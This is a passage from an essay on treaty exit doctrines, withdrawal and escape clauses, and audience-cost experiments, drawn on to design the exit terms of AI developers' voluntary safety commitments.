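Hungary tested the doctrine at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, in the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, then both communist, had agreed to build a system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. A dam at Dunakiliti would send water into a canal through Czechoslovakia to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. Hungary would host a 158-megawatt station downstream at Nagymaros. The two countries would split the costs and the electricity equally.

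The treaty had no termination clause. It required both countries to protect water quality, nature and fishing, and it left the means of protecting water quality and nature to a joint plan, which the countries amended often. They also revised the timetable by agreement, slowing the work in 1983 at Hungary's request and speeding it up again in February 1989.

Three months after agreeing to speed up the work, Hungary's government suspended it at Nagymaros in response to intense criticism at home. It abandoned that part of the project in October 1989. Czechoslovakia then began building a substitute, called Variant C, to divert the river on Czechoslovak territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end in six days. Czechoslovakia dammed the river that October, and Slovakia took over Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute after the country split in 1993.

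The Convention did not apply directly because both countries had ratified it after signing the treaty. The judges relied instead on customary law (rules that bind states through general practice), which Article 62 largely reflects. They rejected every change of circumstances that Hungary pleaded.

| Change that Hungary pleaded | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The political order that the treaty had served, including "socialist integration", had disappeared | The treaty was for energy, flood control and navigation, so the political order was relevant but not an essential basis of consent |
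| Both countries had moved to market economies | The economic system was not an essential basis of consent either |
| The project looked less profitable than in 1977 | Nothing showed that profits would fall far enough to transform the obligations radically |
| Environmental knowledge and environmental law had advanced | These developments were not completely unforeseen, and the treaty gave the parties a way to respond to them |

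Hungary argued that the changes should count together even if none was enough alone. The International Court of Justice found them insufficient both individually and collectively.

Hungary's other arguments failed too. A state of necessity can excuse a country for not performing a treaty, but it does not end the treaty, and the duty to perform returns when the necessity ends. Hungary also claimed that joint operation had become impossible, but the judges replied that, if so, this was originally because Hungary had not built its share. Nor could Hungary justify ending the treaty by pointing to Variant C, because Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river, five months after Hungary's notice of termination.

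Hungary may well have been sincere. The judges accepted that the scientific reports, though often contradictory, showed considerable effects on the environment. The doctrine therefore kept in place a treaty that Hungary had a serious reason to want changed. It allows such errors to protect the other party, which had already spent years and large sums relying on the promise.

### Why room for adjustment counted against exit

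The International Court of Justice treated the flexibility of the 1977 treaty as a reason for Hungary to stay in it. The treaty's environmental articles let the parties take new knowledge and new legal standards into account when they agreed on the joint plan. The articles were evidence that the parties had expected environmental standards to develop, and they gave Hungary a way to seek changes before leaving.

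By the same reasoning, an organisation whose safety commitment has a usable revision clause should find it harder to justify abandoning the commitment altogether. If a test becomes obsolete, for example, the organisation can use the clause to replace it, so the obsolescence does not by itself entitle the organisation to stop testing.

The Danube treaty also shows how such a clause can fail. Its environmental articles were general, and the parties had to negotiate the specific duties. Hungary insisted that construction stop before the two sides studied the environmental effects, because it thought continued building would prejudice the outcome. Czechoslovakia was willing to study the effects but not to stop building. The judges did not blame either country alone for the deadlock. A revision clause that requires agreement needs a rule for what happens in the meantime. A safety framework would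 therefore need to state whether a disputed safeguard stays in place while reviewers consider removing it.

The International Court of Justice agreed with Slovakia that the treaty was still in force, but allowed some flexibility in how it was carried out. The parties had to negotiate in good faith, apply current environmental standards and, unless they agreed otherwise, operate the works jointly. The court saw no point in building the second dam, at Nagymaros, because both countries had effectively given up the plan that required it, which was to run the system at full power for a few hours a day. The judges held that good faith required the parties to put the treaty's purpose and their own intentions ahead of its literal application.

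Hungary lost the case but did not have to build the dam it had abandoned. This outcome was partly a response to what the two countries had already done in breach of the treaty. The judges denied that unlawful acts could change the law, but they would not order the works Czechoslovakia had built to be demolished. A party that acts first can improve its position even if a court later finds that it acted wrongly. An AI developer could do the same by training a dangerous model before anyone reviews its reasons for doing so.

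### Iceland's promise to go to court

The International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973) concerned a 1961 agreement to let the Court settle disputes over extensions of Iceland's fishing zone. Britain had agreed to stop objecting to Iceland's exclusive zone of 12 nautical miles and to phase out British fishing there over three years. Iceland had agreed to give six months' notice of any further extension and to let either country take a dispute over it to the Court. In 1971 Iceland gave notice that it would extend the zone, and it later set the new limit at 50 miles. Britain took the dispute to the Court, and Iceland refused to appear.

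Iceland's government had argued that circumstances had changed because modern fleets could catch far more fish, which threatened a country that depended on fishing. Its prime minister also pointed to changes in legal opinion. By then, 12-mile zones were widely accepted and Britain claimed one itself, so Britain's 1961 recognition of Iceland's zone was no longer worth much. Britain replied that individual trawlers had become more efficient but fleets had shrunk, and that the total catch of bottom-dwelling fish had changed little since 1960.

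The International Court of Justice held that changes in fishing did not affect Iceland's promise to let it rule on the 50-mile zone, though they might matter to the ruling itself. It therefore did not need to decide who was right about those changes. The 1961 agreement had anticipated this kind of dispute. Britain had also already carried out its side of the agreement, and the Court thought it "particularly inadmissible" for a party that had received that benefit to escape its own obligations.

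The judgment separates a rule from the procedure for disputing it. New facts may show that the rule is wrong while leaving the procedure at least as useful as before. Similarly, a developer could be right that its capability threshold is in the wrong place and still have no good reason to skip the outside review it promised before moving the threshold. Drafters could make the review procedure much harder to change than the thresholds. This would allow mistakes about AI to be corrected without letting the developer decide alone which parts of the commitment were mistaken.

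### A suspension that survived review

In *A. Racke* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Communities accepted a plea of changed circumstances. The European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, had signed a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in 1980 that lowered duties on some Yugoslav goods. In November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war, the Community's Council of ministers suspended the agreement with immediate effect. Racke, a German company that had imported wine from Kosovo, was then billed for the full duty and argued that the suspension was illegal.

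The German court that referred the case thought the war was a fundamental change but doubted that it had radically transformed obligations under what was essentially an economic agreement. The Court of Justice of the European Communities upheld the suspension. The agreement was meant to promote broad cooperation and Yugoslavia's development, which required peace and working institutions there. The Community could still have lowered its customs duties, but the doctrine can apply even when performance remains possible. The judges saw no point in granting preferences to stimulate trade with a country that was breaking up.

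The Danube and Yugoslav cases had different results partly because of how broadly the judges described each agreement's purpose. In the Danube case, they took the purpose to be energy, flood control and navigation, which the two countries still wanted after communism. If they had accepted Hungary's description of the treaty as a vehicle for socialist integration, the end of communism would have removed an essential basis for it. In the Yugoslav case, the judges described the agreement's purpose so broadly that peace was essential to it. Someone who wants to leave a commitment therefore has a reason to describe its purpose in whatever way makes the change look most important. Drafters can limit this by listing, at the start, the circumstances they are relying on.

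The Court of Justice of the European Communities also applied a lenient standard of review. Because the rules were complex and some of the concepts imprecise, it asked only whether the Council had made "manifest errors of assessment". The judgment is weaker evidence for the plea than a ruling in a dispute between the Community and Yugoslavia would have been, because the Community's own court was reviewing a decision by the Community's Council in a case brought by a wine importer.

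The doctrine let the Community end the lower duties only about six months early, because the agreement allowed withdrawal on six months' notice and the Council gave notice two weeks after the suspension. Without the suspension, the lower duties would have lasted until about late May 1992. Racke had released its wine for sale on 7 May, so the doctrine decided its case.

The two courts also seem to differ on procedure. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice noted that both countries agreed Articles 65 to 67 generally reflect customary law, and it held that Hungary's six days' notice was premature. The Court of Justice of the European Communities held that the specific requirements of Article 65 were not customary law, though it noted that the Community had warned in October 1991 that it would end the agreement if the parties to the conflict did not observe a ceasefire. The rulings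 are compatible if custom requires fair warning without fixing its length, but a state that wants to leave a treaty quickly could then dispute how much warning it must give.

### Is it a real exit?

The plea of changed circumstances is so narrow that it may not be an exit at all. The International Court of Justice held that it applies "only in exceptional cases", and neither Hungary nor Iceland succeeded with it. The Community did succeed, but under a lenient test and with a withdrawal clause available. The narrowness of the plea also did not make governments comply. Hungary had stopped building years before the judgment, and Iceland refused to appear in court. Similarly, in Rosendorff and Milner's model of trade agreements, a party under enough pressure breaks the agreement if leaving temporarily is too burdensome.

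A defender can reply that much of the doctrine's effect comes before anyone goes to court. If Northland could leave whenever the town grew, it would have no reason to offer Southland anything. Because it usually can't, it needs Southland's consent, which it might get by paying for a new reservoir or accepting a longer treaty with a cap on the amount of water. A narrow exit therefore pushes the parties to renegotiate, which gives the party that would lose from a change a say in its terms. Courts hear the pleas where negotiation failed, so a poor record there does not show that the doctrine is useless.

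The evidence for this reply is thin. Hungary and Czechoslovakia renegotiated their timetable twice, but only when both wanted to. Britain and Iceland signed an interim agreement in November 1973, nine months after the judgment on jurisdiction, but other pressures could also explain the agreement. The Danube talks failed for years even though Hungary had no easy way out.

A narrow exit probably does give parties an incentive to renegotiate, but this depends on the other side being willing to bargain. If the other side profits from the old terms and refuses every change, a narrow exit gives it a veto. The International Court of Justice tried to address this by requiring meaningful negotiations, in which a party can't insist on its own position without considering any change to it. That duty is hard to enforce, but it at least makes refusing to bargain a breach.

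### From treaties to company pledges

A company could model the exit terms of a voluntary safety policy on treaty law, so that good intentions alone would not justify leaving a commitment. To leave, the company would have to identify which circumstance changed, show that the commitment depended on it, and explain why the available revision clause was not enough. It would have to give these reasons before acting and allow time for objections. It could not rely on a change caused by its own failure to keep the commitment. For example, a developer that never built the promised security could not cite the lack of security as a reason to drop the requirement.

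The treaty version works because there is a counterparty, which would be harder to copy. Northland needs Southland's consent to change their treaty, and Southland will read Northland's reasons closely because it loses its water if it accepts bad ones. A one-sided corporate pledge has no such counterparty. The people it protects are mostly members of the public, who did not negotiate it and usually have no right to object when the company changes it. The company may have benefited from the pledge, much as Iceland gained its fishing zone, but nobody can require the company to keep the pledge in return.

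A company also usually decides for itself whether its reasons are good enough. The review in the wine case was lenient, but the judges had not made the decision they were reviewing. Without a court or equivalent reviewer, the company can choose how broadly to describe a pledge's purpose and what counts as unforeseen, and nobody has the authority to correct a bad choice.

The most important difference between a treaty and a pledge is that whoever makes a pledge is usually free to amend it. Hungary needed the changed-circumstances doctrine because it could not rewrite the Danube treaty alone. A company whose board can rewrite its safety framework by a vote never has to plead changed circumstances. Copying the conditions of Article 62 into the framework would therefore achieve little if the board could delete them by the same vote. The conditions would restrain the company only if it first gave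 up part of its power to amend, for instance by requiring an outside body's consent before it could loosen a safeguard or change the conditions.

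## How states have used withdrawal and escape clauses

Governments seldom have to invoke changed circumstances to leave a treaty, because most treaties contain a withdrawal clause. They have used these clauses more than 1,500 times since 1945, leaving a long record of how notice periods, stated reasons and time limits work in practice. This record is harder to interpret than the models, because governments choose which clauses to accept when they sign a treaty and rarely have to explain why they leave.

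### How common exits are

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements that states concluded between 1925 and 2004 on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), she reports that 70% have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause. Thirteen agreements, about 6%, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit. In the opening chapter of the same book, *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones have a time limit.

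Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a time limit can be what makes a commitment believable. One example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing harvests wanted room to expand. Neither side would probably have accepted the other's terms forever, but both could accept a temporary division that they would later renegotiate. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the 1962 agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 one, and the cooperation lasted through four successive agreements.

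Permanent treaties sometimes last because they require little. Koremenos suggests that the coffee agreements changed governments' behavior more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination, whose terms are vaguer.

The coffee case fits a wider pattern. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, finds that states use time limits more when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out, and less when doing so is burdensome. She had one group of coders judge how uncertain the parties were and another record the treaty's terms, so that no coder would infer uncertainty from the presence of a time limit. The first group had to judge uncertainty from the agreement's goals and historical background because negotiators often leave no record of what worried them, according to a 2009 working paper on the project.

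An expiry date also shifts the burden of persuasion from the party that wants new terms to the party that wants to keep the old ones. That worked for coffee because every exporter lost something if the talks failed. An AI developer may lose nothing by letting its pledge lapse, so an expiry date could free it from the promise without any renegotiation.

### How often states leave

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer made the first broad count of treaty exits. He found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or roughly one exit for every 21 entries. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. But only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had ever had a member withdraw.

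These figures show that states can have an exit for decades without using it, but not that the exit was harmless or that the commitments were strong. A government that expects a treaty to be burdensome may never join, and one that finds it burdensome later may quietly break it. Helfer also points out that many treaties require so little that no state needs to leave.

Some of the exits he counted were routine. Foreign ministries occasionally review their old treaties and leave the obsolete ones, and joining a revised labour convention can automatically end membership of the earlier version. Of the 265 treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14% had lost at least one member by the end of 2004, a higher share than for later treaties, which may mean that treaties become obsolete with age. But the count omits threats to leave and notices that governments cancelled before they took effect. The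 United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, then cancelled the notice after obtaining the changes it wanted to airlines' liability.

The databases rarely record why a state left. Most withdrawal clauses require no reason, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs giving the date of departure. Helfer's count therefore doesn't show how many of the 1,547 exits followed an honest change of judgment and how many happened because the commitment had become inconvenient.

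States have left international organizations even when the founding treaty had no withdrawal clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization. All of them returned within a few years. The organizations agreed to treat the departures as temporary absences, and the returning states often paid part of the dues they had missed.

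Helfer expects a government that withdraws from a treaty by the rules to suffer less damage to its reputation than one that breaks the treaty, because it has given public warning and shown that it takes procedure seriously. Averell Schmidt, a political scientist who analysed the treaties registered with the United Nations, argues that a withdrawal still harms a state's relations with the treaty's other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. A company that makes a pledge on its own has no treaty partners to penalise it in this way.

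States generally don't give reasons for withdrawing from treaties, and arms control treaties are the main exception. Many of them require a departing state to explain what has changed and to wait before its withdrawal takes effect. They usually let that state decide whether its reasons are good enough.

### North Korea and the paused notice

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Article X lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and state what the events are.

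On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors had found signs that its account of its plutonium was incomplete and had asked to see two undeclared sites. The government gave this request and joint military exercises by the United States and South Korea as its reasons for leaving. The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, questioned whether these were the extraordinary events that Article X requires. Their objection had no legal effect because the article lets the withdrawing state decide whether events qualify.

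The three-month notice period mattered more than the stated reasons for leaving. During that time the United States opened talks with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. If the withdrawal had been immediate, negotiators would have had to persuade North Korea to rejoin the treaty rather than stay in it. In 1994 the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. The freeze at its main nuclear site lasted about eight years.

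But the delay also gave North Korea leverage, and the deal rewarded it for threatening to leave. Staying in the treaty also did not mean complying with it. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. The fuel deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It claimed that it had used up all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993, before suspending its withdrawal. Many governments thought it had to give a new three months' notice, with a new statement of reasons. The treaty has no provision for pausing a notice, and its members have never formally agreed on whether North Korea is still one of them.

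North Korea in effect kept a withdrawal notice pending for almost ten years. A developer could do the same under a safety framework with a waiting period. A drafter could prevent this by stating that a notice lapses if the party suspends it, or that it expires after a year.

The Security Council could still act against North Korea after it left the treaty, as Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, insisted in an interview that Helfer quotes. But the Council imposed no sanctions over the withdrawal itself. It acted in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

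### The United States and missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The idea was that neither side would dare strike first if it could not stop the other's retaliation. Its exit clause resembled the NPT's, but required six months' notice.

In May 2001, President George W. Bush called for the United States to move beyond the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He gave formal notice of withdrawal that December, three months after the September 11 attacks. The United States said that hostile states and other groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against it, and that several states were developing long-range missiles.

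Some of the stated reasons were easy to check. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and the Soviet Union, whose arsenal had been the reason for the treaty, no longer existed. But Bush had also campaigned on building missile defences, and would have wanted to leave whether or not anyone could prove a new threat. The stated reasons don't show which consideration led him to withdraw, and probably both did. Helfer, quoting an earlier study, notes that the clause left all its conditions to the judgment of the withdrawing party.

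The notice period didn't change the decision, but it gave both countries time to adjust. In May 2002, three weeks before the exit took effect, Bush and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, signed a treaty to reduce their deployed nuclear warheads. Russia retaliated only mildly, declaring the day after the American exit that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never come into force.

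The United States also waited out the six-month notice period before building missile silos in Alaska. It broke ground on 15 June 2002, two days after the treaty ended. The delay did little harm, because the government expected to need the silos for decades and support for them had already lasted through several elections. Some members of Congress sued in the last days of the notice period, arguing that the president could not leave a treaty without Congress's approval. A court dismissed the case that December.

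### Landmines on Russia's borders

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, has stricter exit terms than the NPT or the ABM Treaty. A departing state must give six months' notice and "a full explanation of the reasons motivating this withdrawal" (quoted in Helfer). If it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and Finland's government followed in April. They argued that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had made the region much more dangerous, and that Russia, which never joined the convention, was using mines on a large scale. Their parliaments approved withdrawal by wide margins, with a vote of 157 to 18 in Finland. The three Baltic states gave notice in June, Finland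 in July and Poland in August.

None of the five states reversed its decision to withdraw during the six-month notice period, despite objections from humanitarian organizations and other members. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in late December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. By then Poland had said it planned to resume making anti-personnel mines.

These five withdrawals look more like honest updating than most. Anyone could check that the invasion had happened, and the five governments had kept their promise during calmer years, when leaving would have been just as legal. But whether the invasion made the ban a mistake was a matter of judgment. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the convention, and critics of the withdrawals doubted that mines would add enough to modern defences to justify the civilian deaths.

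The rule about wartime probably made these exits come earlier. It is meant to stop a government from dropping the ban just when its soldiers want to lay mines. But a government that fears an attack next year has a reason to leave now, because it can't leave once the attack has begun. The Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners and the wounded, contain a similar rule, but it seems less likely to cause early exits, presumably because few governments expect to gain by leaving.

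Ukraine waited until it was already at war, when it could no longer complete a withdrawal. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. The text does not provide for suspension, and several other members objected.

A safety framework that let a developer loosen its safeguards only while its models were far from a capability threshold would have the same two effects. It would stop the developer from loosening them when it was most tempted to, but it would also encourage a nervous developer to loosen them early in case it needed the freedom later.

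### Delay and a change of government

A notice period can delay a withdrawal long enough for a new leader to reverse it soon after it takes effect. Huikuri (2023) gives the example of the Paris Agreement on climate change, which barred members from giving notice in the first three years and then made them wait another year to leave. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit did not take effect until 4 November 2020, one day after he lost the election. His successor, Joe Biden, rejoined the agreement 107 days after the exit.

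The Paris Agreement's three-year bar on withdrawal applied only once. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he gave notice within days, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, with three years of his term remaining. The effect of a waiting period depends on when in the political cycle a government gives notice, since a wait that outlasts one government may end well within the next one's term. Companies have no fixed elections, so after a six-month wait at a developer, the same executives would usually still be in charge. To provide a separate check, the framework could also require a different group, such as newly appointed directors, to confirm the change.

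### Trade safeguards and the duty to prove injury

Trade agreements have the most detailed escape clauses, because governments have used and rewritten these clauses for more than seventy years. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which took effect in 1948, limited the tariffs its members could charge. Article XIX let a member raise a tariff again if unforeseen developments and its tariff promises led to a surge of imports that caused or threatened serious injury to domestic producers. The member had to consult the exporting countries. If the two sides could not agree, the exporting countries could withdraw concessions of about equal value.

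In practice, a country that used the clause was expected to offer compensation, for example by lowering its tariffs on other goods. Many governments avoided the clause by pressing exporters to accept "voluntary" limits, as the United States did with Japanese cars in 1981. These arrangements required no proof of injury and no compensation to other countries.

The WTO replaced the GATT system in 1995, and its Agreement on Safeguards banned the voluntary limits and tightened the escape clause. A government must now hold a public investigation, hear from importers and exporters, and publish its findings on serious injury. Protection may last up to four years, or eight with an extension that requires new evidence, and the government must relax it in steps. Developing countries may keep protection in place for two more years.

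The agreement also contains the bar on repeated use that Bagwell and Staiger modelled. The bar lasts as long as the earlier protection did, and at least two years unless that protection was very brief.

The agreement also weakened the requirement to compensate exporters. A country that protects an industry must still try to offer compensation, but exporters generally can't retaliate for the first three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the protection follows the rules. A government with a well-supported case can therefore protect an industry for three years without compensating exporters or facing retaliation.

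In a 2009 article, *Seeking Escape*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc found that compensation had given way to appeal to exception, in which a government justifies its exit instead of offering something in return. His finding challenges the view, which Rosendorff and Milner modeled, that an escape clause works only if a government that uses it must give something up on terms agreed in advance.

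Pelc developed the argument in a book, *Making and bending international rules*. One chapter, *A Theory of the Design of Flexibility* (2016), argues that the main existing explanation of escape clauses conflicts with governments' domestic reasons for signing trade agreements. Suppose a government signs partly so that it can refuse when a steel company asks for protection. If the agreement lets the government escape whenever it pays compensation, the company can lobby it to pay, especially when the burden falls on other industries or on taxpayers. If the government may escape only after an unusual surge of imports, it can tell the company in other years that the rules do not allow protection.

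The same argument applies to an AI developer whose safety staff want a reason to refuse a product manager. If they say the company would have to pay for what the manager wants, the manager can try to find the money. It is harder to get around "We can't do that unless the outside testers agree that the threat has gone."

A supporter of the price view could answer that having to prove its case also burdens the escaping state. A safeguard investigation takes months, retaliation becomes possible later, and each use rules out the next. The WTO rules therefore combine a requirement of proof with a price, and Pelc's finding is strongest against the narrower claim that the escaping party must compensate those it harms.

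### When nobody can enforce the answer

It is less clear how well the duty of proof prevents abuse. In March 2002 the United States put tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of steel, planning to keep them for three years and a day. An American agency had investigated and found serious injury to the domestic industry. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in November 2003 that the United States had not justified the tariffs properly, and the European Union prepared to retaliate. President Bush removed the tariffs that December, saying they had achieved their purpose.

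The review cut the protection short by more than a year, but American steelmakers had already had 21 months of it. WTO rulings generally require a country to end a violation but not to make up for past harm. As in the Danube case, a party that acts first can lose the dispute and still keep most of what it wanted.

Governments also use whichever escape mechanism is easiest. Antidumping rules let a country tax imports that foreign firms sell below the price they charge in their own market. These rules set a lower standard of injury than safeguards do, let governments single out particular exporters, and require no compensation. Governments have opened thousands of antidumping cases since 1995, compared with a few hundred safeguard investigations.

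In 2018 the United States put new tariffs on steel and aluminium and defended them under the WTO's national security exception, arguing that only the country itself could judge its security needs. A WTO panel disagreed in 2022, and the United States rejected the ruling. It had also been blocking the appointment of appeal judges, which has left the WTO without a working appeals body since December 2019. Someone has to review a country's claim to an exception, and here a powerful member was able to disable the review.

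### Whether exits allow stronger promises

Exit clauses may be worth having, even if states sometimes abuse them, if they lead states to promise more. Helfer describes a tradeoff for drafters. An easy exit attracts more members and may let them accept deeper commitments, but once the treaty is in force, it also makes members reluctant to invest in complying with it, because their partners might soon leave.

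In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt used antidumping rules to test whether escape clauses make countries more willing to commit. A government can use these rules properly only if it has passed a law and set up a procedure for investigations, which some countries had done and others had not. The countries able to use the rules were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

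The cause could run the other way, with a government's willingness to make deep commitments leading it to pass an antidumping law. A government that has already decided to open its markets may pass one to calm the industries that will face new competition. Kucik and Reinhardt tried to allow for this by statistically modelling which countries adopt such laws, and the effect remained. This makes their result better evidence than a simple comparison, but because the laws were not assigned at random, it still depends on the model having captured the main reasons countries adopt them.

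The same difficulty affects comparisons between treaties. If agreements with generous exit clauses last longer, the clauses may be the reason, or careful negotiators may have written both good exit clauses and good terms. Koremenos found that states match time limits to uncertainty, so treaties with time limits face different problems from those without them, which makes the limits' effect even harder to measure.

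The trade result suggests that AI developers might sign a stronger commitment if it included a well-designed exit. The exit that Kucik and Reinhardt studied required an investigation and published findings, and its use could be challenged at the WTO. A competitor clause that a developer can invoke just by asserting that it applies has none of these safeguards, and their study gives no reason to expect that it would lead to a stronger commitment.

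## Experiments and audits on revised promises and plans

Governments choose their own exit clauses, so comparing treaties can't show what effect a clause has. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning the terms of a promise or the excuse for breaking it. Political scientists have done this with hypothetical presidents, and economists with real savings accounts. Auditors have also checked how often scientists follow the research plans they post before collecting data. None of these studies involved an AI company, so each result's relevance to AI companies depends on how closely they resemble presidents, savers or scientists.

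### The penalty for an empty threat

Political scientists call the penalty the public imposes on leaders who drop a public commitment an audience cost. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of it, using a survey of more than a thousand American adults. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to send troops but sent none. American troops stayed home in both versions, so any difference in respondents' opinion of the president came from the broken threat.

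The empty threat lowered the president's ratings by 16 percentage points. Asked why they disapproved, 72% of respondents cited his saying one thing and doing another. The drop was larger when the president had escalated further before giving in.

A penalty for backing down does not by itself make a threat believable. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that a leader also has to consider how the public would react to a war. Likewise, under the sorting condition for exit penalties, a penalty deters a party from abandoning a commitment for convenience only if it exceeds what the party would gain. A 16-point drop could lose a president the next election, but an AI developer faces no election, and most of its customers have probably never read its safety framework.

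### What citing new information does

Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, tested whether a good reason reduces the penalty for backing down. In their survey experiment, some respondents learned that the president had dropped his threat after receiving new information. Of these, 39% approved of how he handled the crisis, compared with 33% of those whose president had never made a threat. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a remaining penalty.

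In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues repeated this test and added the case of a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. They recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the American public. They randomly divided it into six groups of about 370.

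| What the president said | What he did | Reason given | Share approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| He would stay out | Stayed out | None | 51% |
| He would send troops | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| He would send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| He would send troops | Sent troops | None | 53% |
| He would stay out | Sent troops | None | 41% |
| He would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |

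Backing down from a threat lowered the president's approval by 22 points, and breaking a promise to stay out of the war lowered it by 12. New information turned the 22-point penalty into a 14-point reward, so a president who threatened and then reconsidered did better than one who never threatened. It also reduced the 12-point penalty for joining the war to about 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

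A developer's promise not to train or release a dangerous model is a promise to hold back, so breaking it looks more like joining a war after promising to stay out than like dropping a threat. That would suggest a smaller penalty. But Levy and colleagues think people may have been lenient about joining the war partly because the promise to stay out was vague. The threat had a stated trigger, while respondents could read "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". Respondents who received no explanation were also 8 points more likely to assume the president had new information if he joined the war than if he dropped a threat.

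If vagueness explains the leniency, a safety framework with exact capability thresholds will expose its developer to a larger penalty than one with loose wording. A developer that expects to change its mind then has a reason to write loosely. Levy and colleagues left the vagueness explanation for later studies to test.

Answers to their follow-up questions also show that explaining a broken commitment can restore approval more than trust. After either kind of broken commitment, the share of respondents who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises rose by more than 30 points. When the president had joined the war, citing new information brought approval almost back to normal but restored credibility only modestly. The researchers call these answers preliminary, since respondents may have understood the questions differently. Lost credibility probably matters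 more than lost approval for a safety framework, because people may accept a developer's reasons for dropping one safeguard and still doubt that it will keep the next.

It is also unclear what the public is punishing. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), which describes another survey experiment, argues that respondents who learn only that a leader backed down have to guess why, and many conclude that he is incompetent. In that experiment, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. An explanation may therefore help mainly by making the leader look competent. If so, the public would be a weak enforcer of promises, because a developer that abandons a safeguard skilfully and for profit doesn't look incompetent.

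### Can audiences tell a true reason from a false one?

These experiments mostly do not test whether audiences can tell if the facts behind a reversal have really changed. In the study by Levy and colleagues, the researchers themselves told respondents that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with him, so respondents had no reason to doubt either statement. A follow-up survey separated the two and found that each alone reduced the penalty for the reversal, with new intelligence working slightly better than expert agreement. No respondent read a false claim, so the results show only that people penalize a reversal less when they believe the facts have changed.

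A better test would give every respondent the same explanation but vary the evidence. One group might see an intelligence report that supports the president, and another a report that contradicts him. If both groups forgave him equally, requiring an explanation would not separate honest updating from convenient abandonment. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) give some reason to worry about this in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, which found that a justification lowered the penalty even among people who doubted the leader's credibility.

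People may become too suspicious once someone questions the motive. Robison (2021), in *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?*, ran three survey experiments in which a politician explains an unpopular action and a critic then offers a less flattering explanation. In one, a fictional state legislator votes to cut school funding in his own district. He says the change will make funding fairer across the state, while critics suggest it will enrich his campaign donors.

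Another experiment used a real reversal by Kirsten Gillibrand, who had supported gun rights before she became a US senator and then came to support gun control. She explained that she had met the families of people killed by guns and learned about the consequences of gun violence. A developer makes a similar claim when it says that experience has changed its view of a safeguard. Respondents who read only her explanation rated her higher than those who read none. Respondents who read both the explanation and her opponents' charge of "political opportunism" rated her lower than those who read only the explanation.

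Robison made four such comparisons, because the third experiment covered two senators. The accusation lowered ratings in all four. In three of them, a politician who gave an explanation and then faced an accusation was rated worse than one who gave no explanation and faced no accusation. Explaining was therefore not enough protection, though the results don't show that it backfired, since no group read an accusation without an explanation.

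Accusers with nothing obvious to gain did the most damage, but even less credible ones could do some. In an experiment about electricity prices, a politician's ratings fell even when the critic was a rival trailing him in a primary election. Members of the politician's own party also rated him lower.

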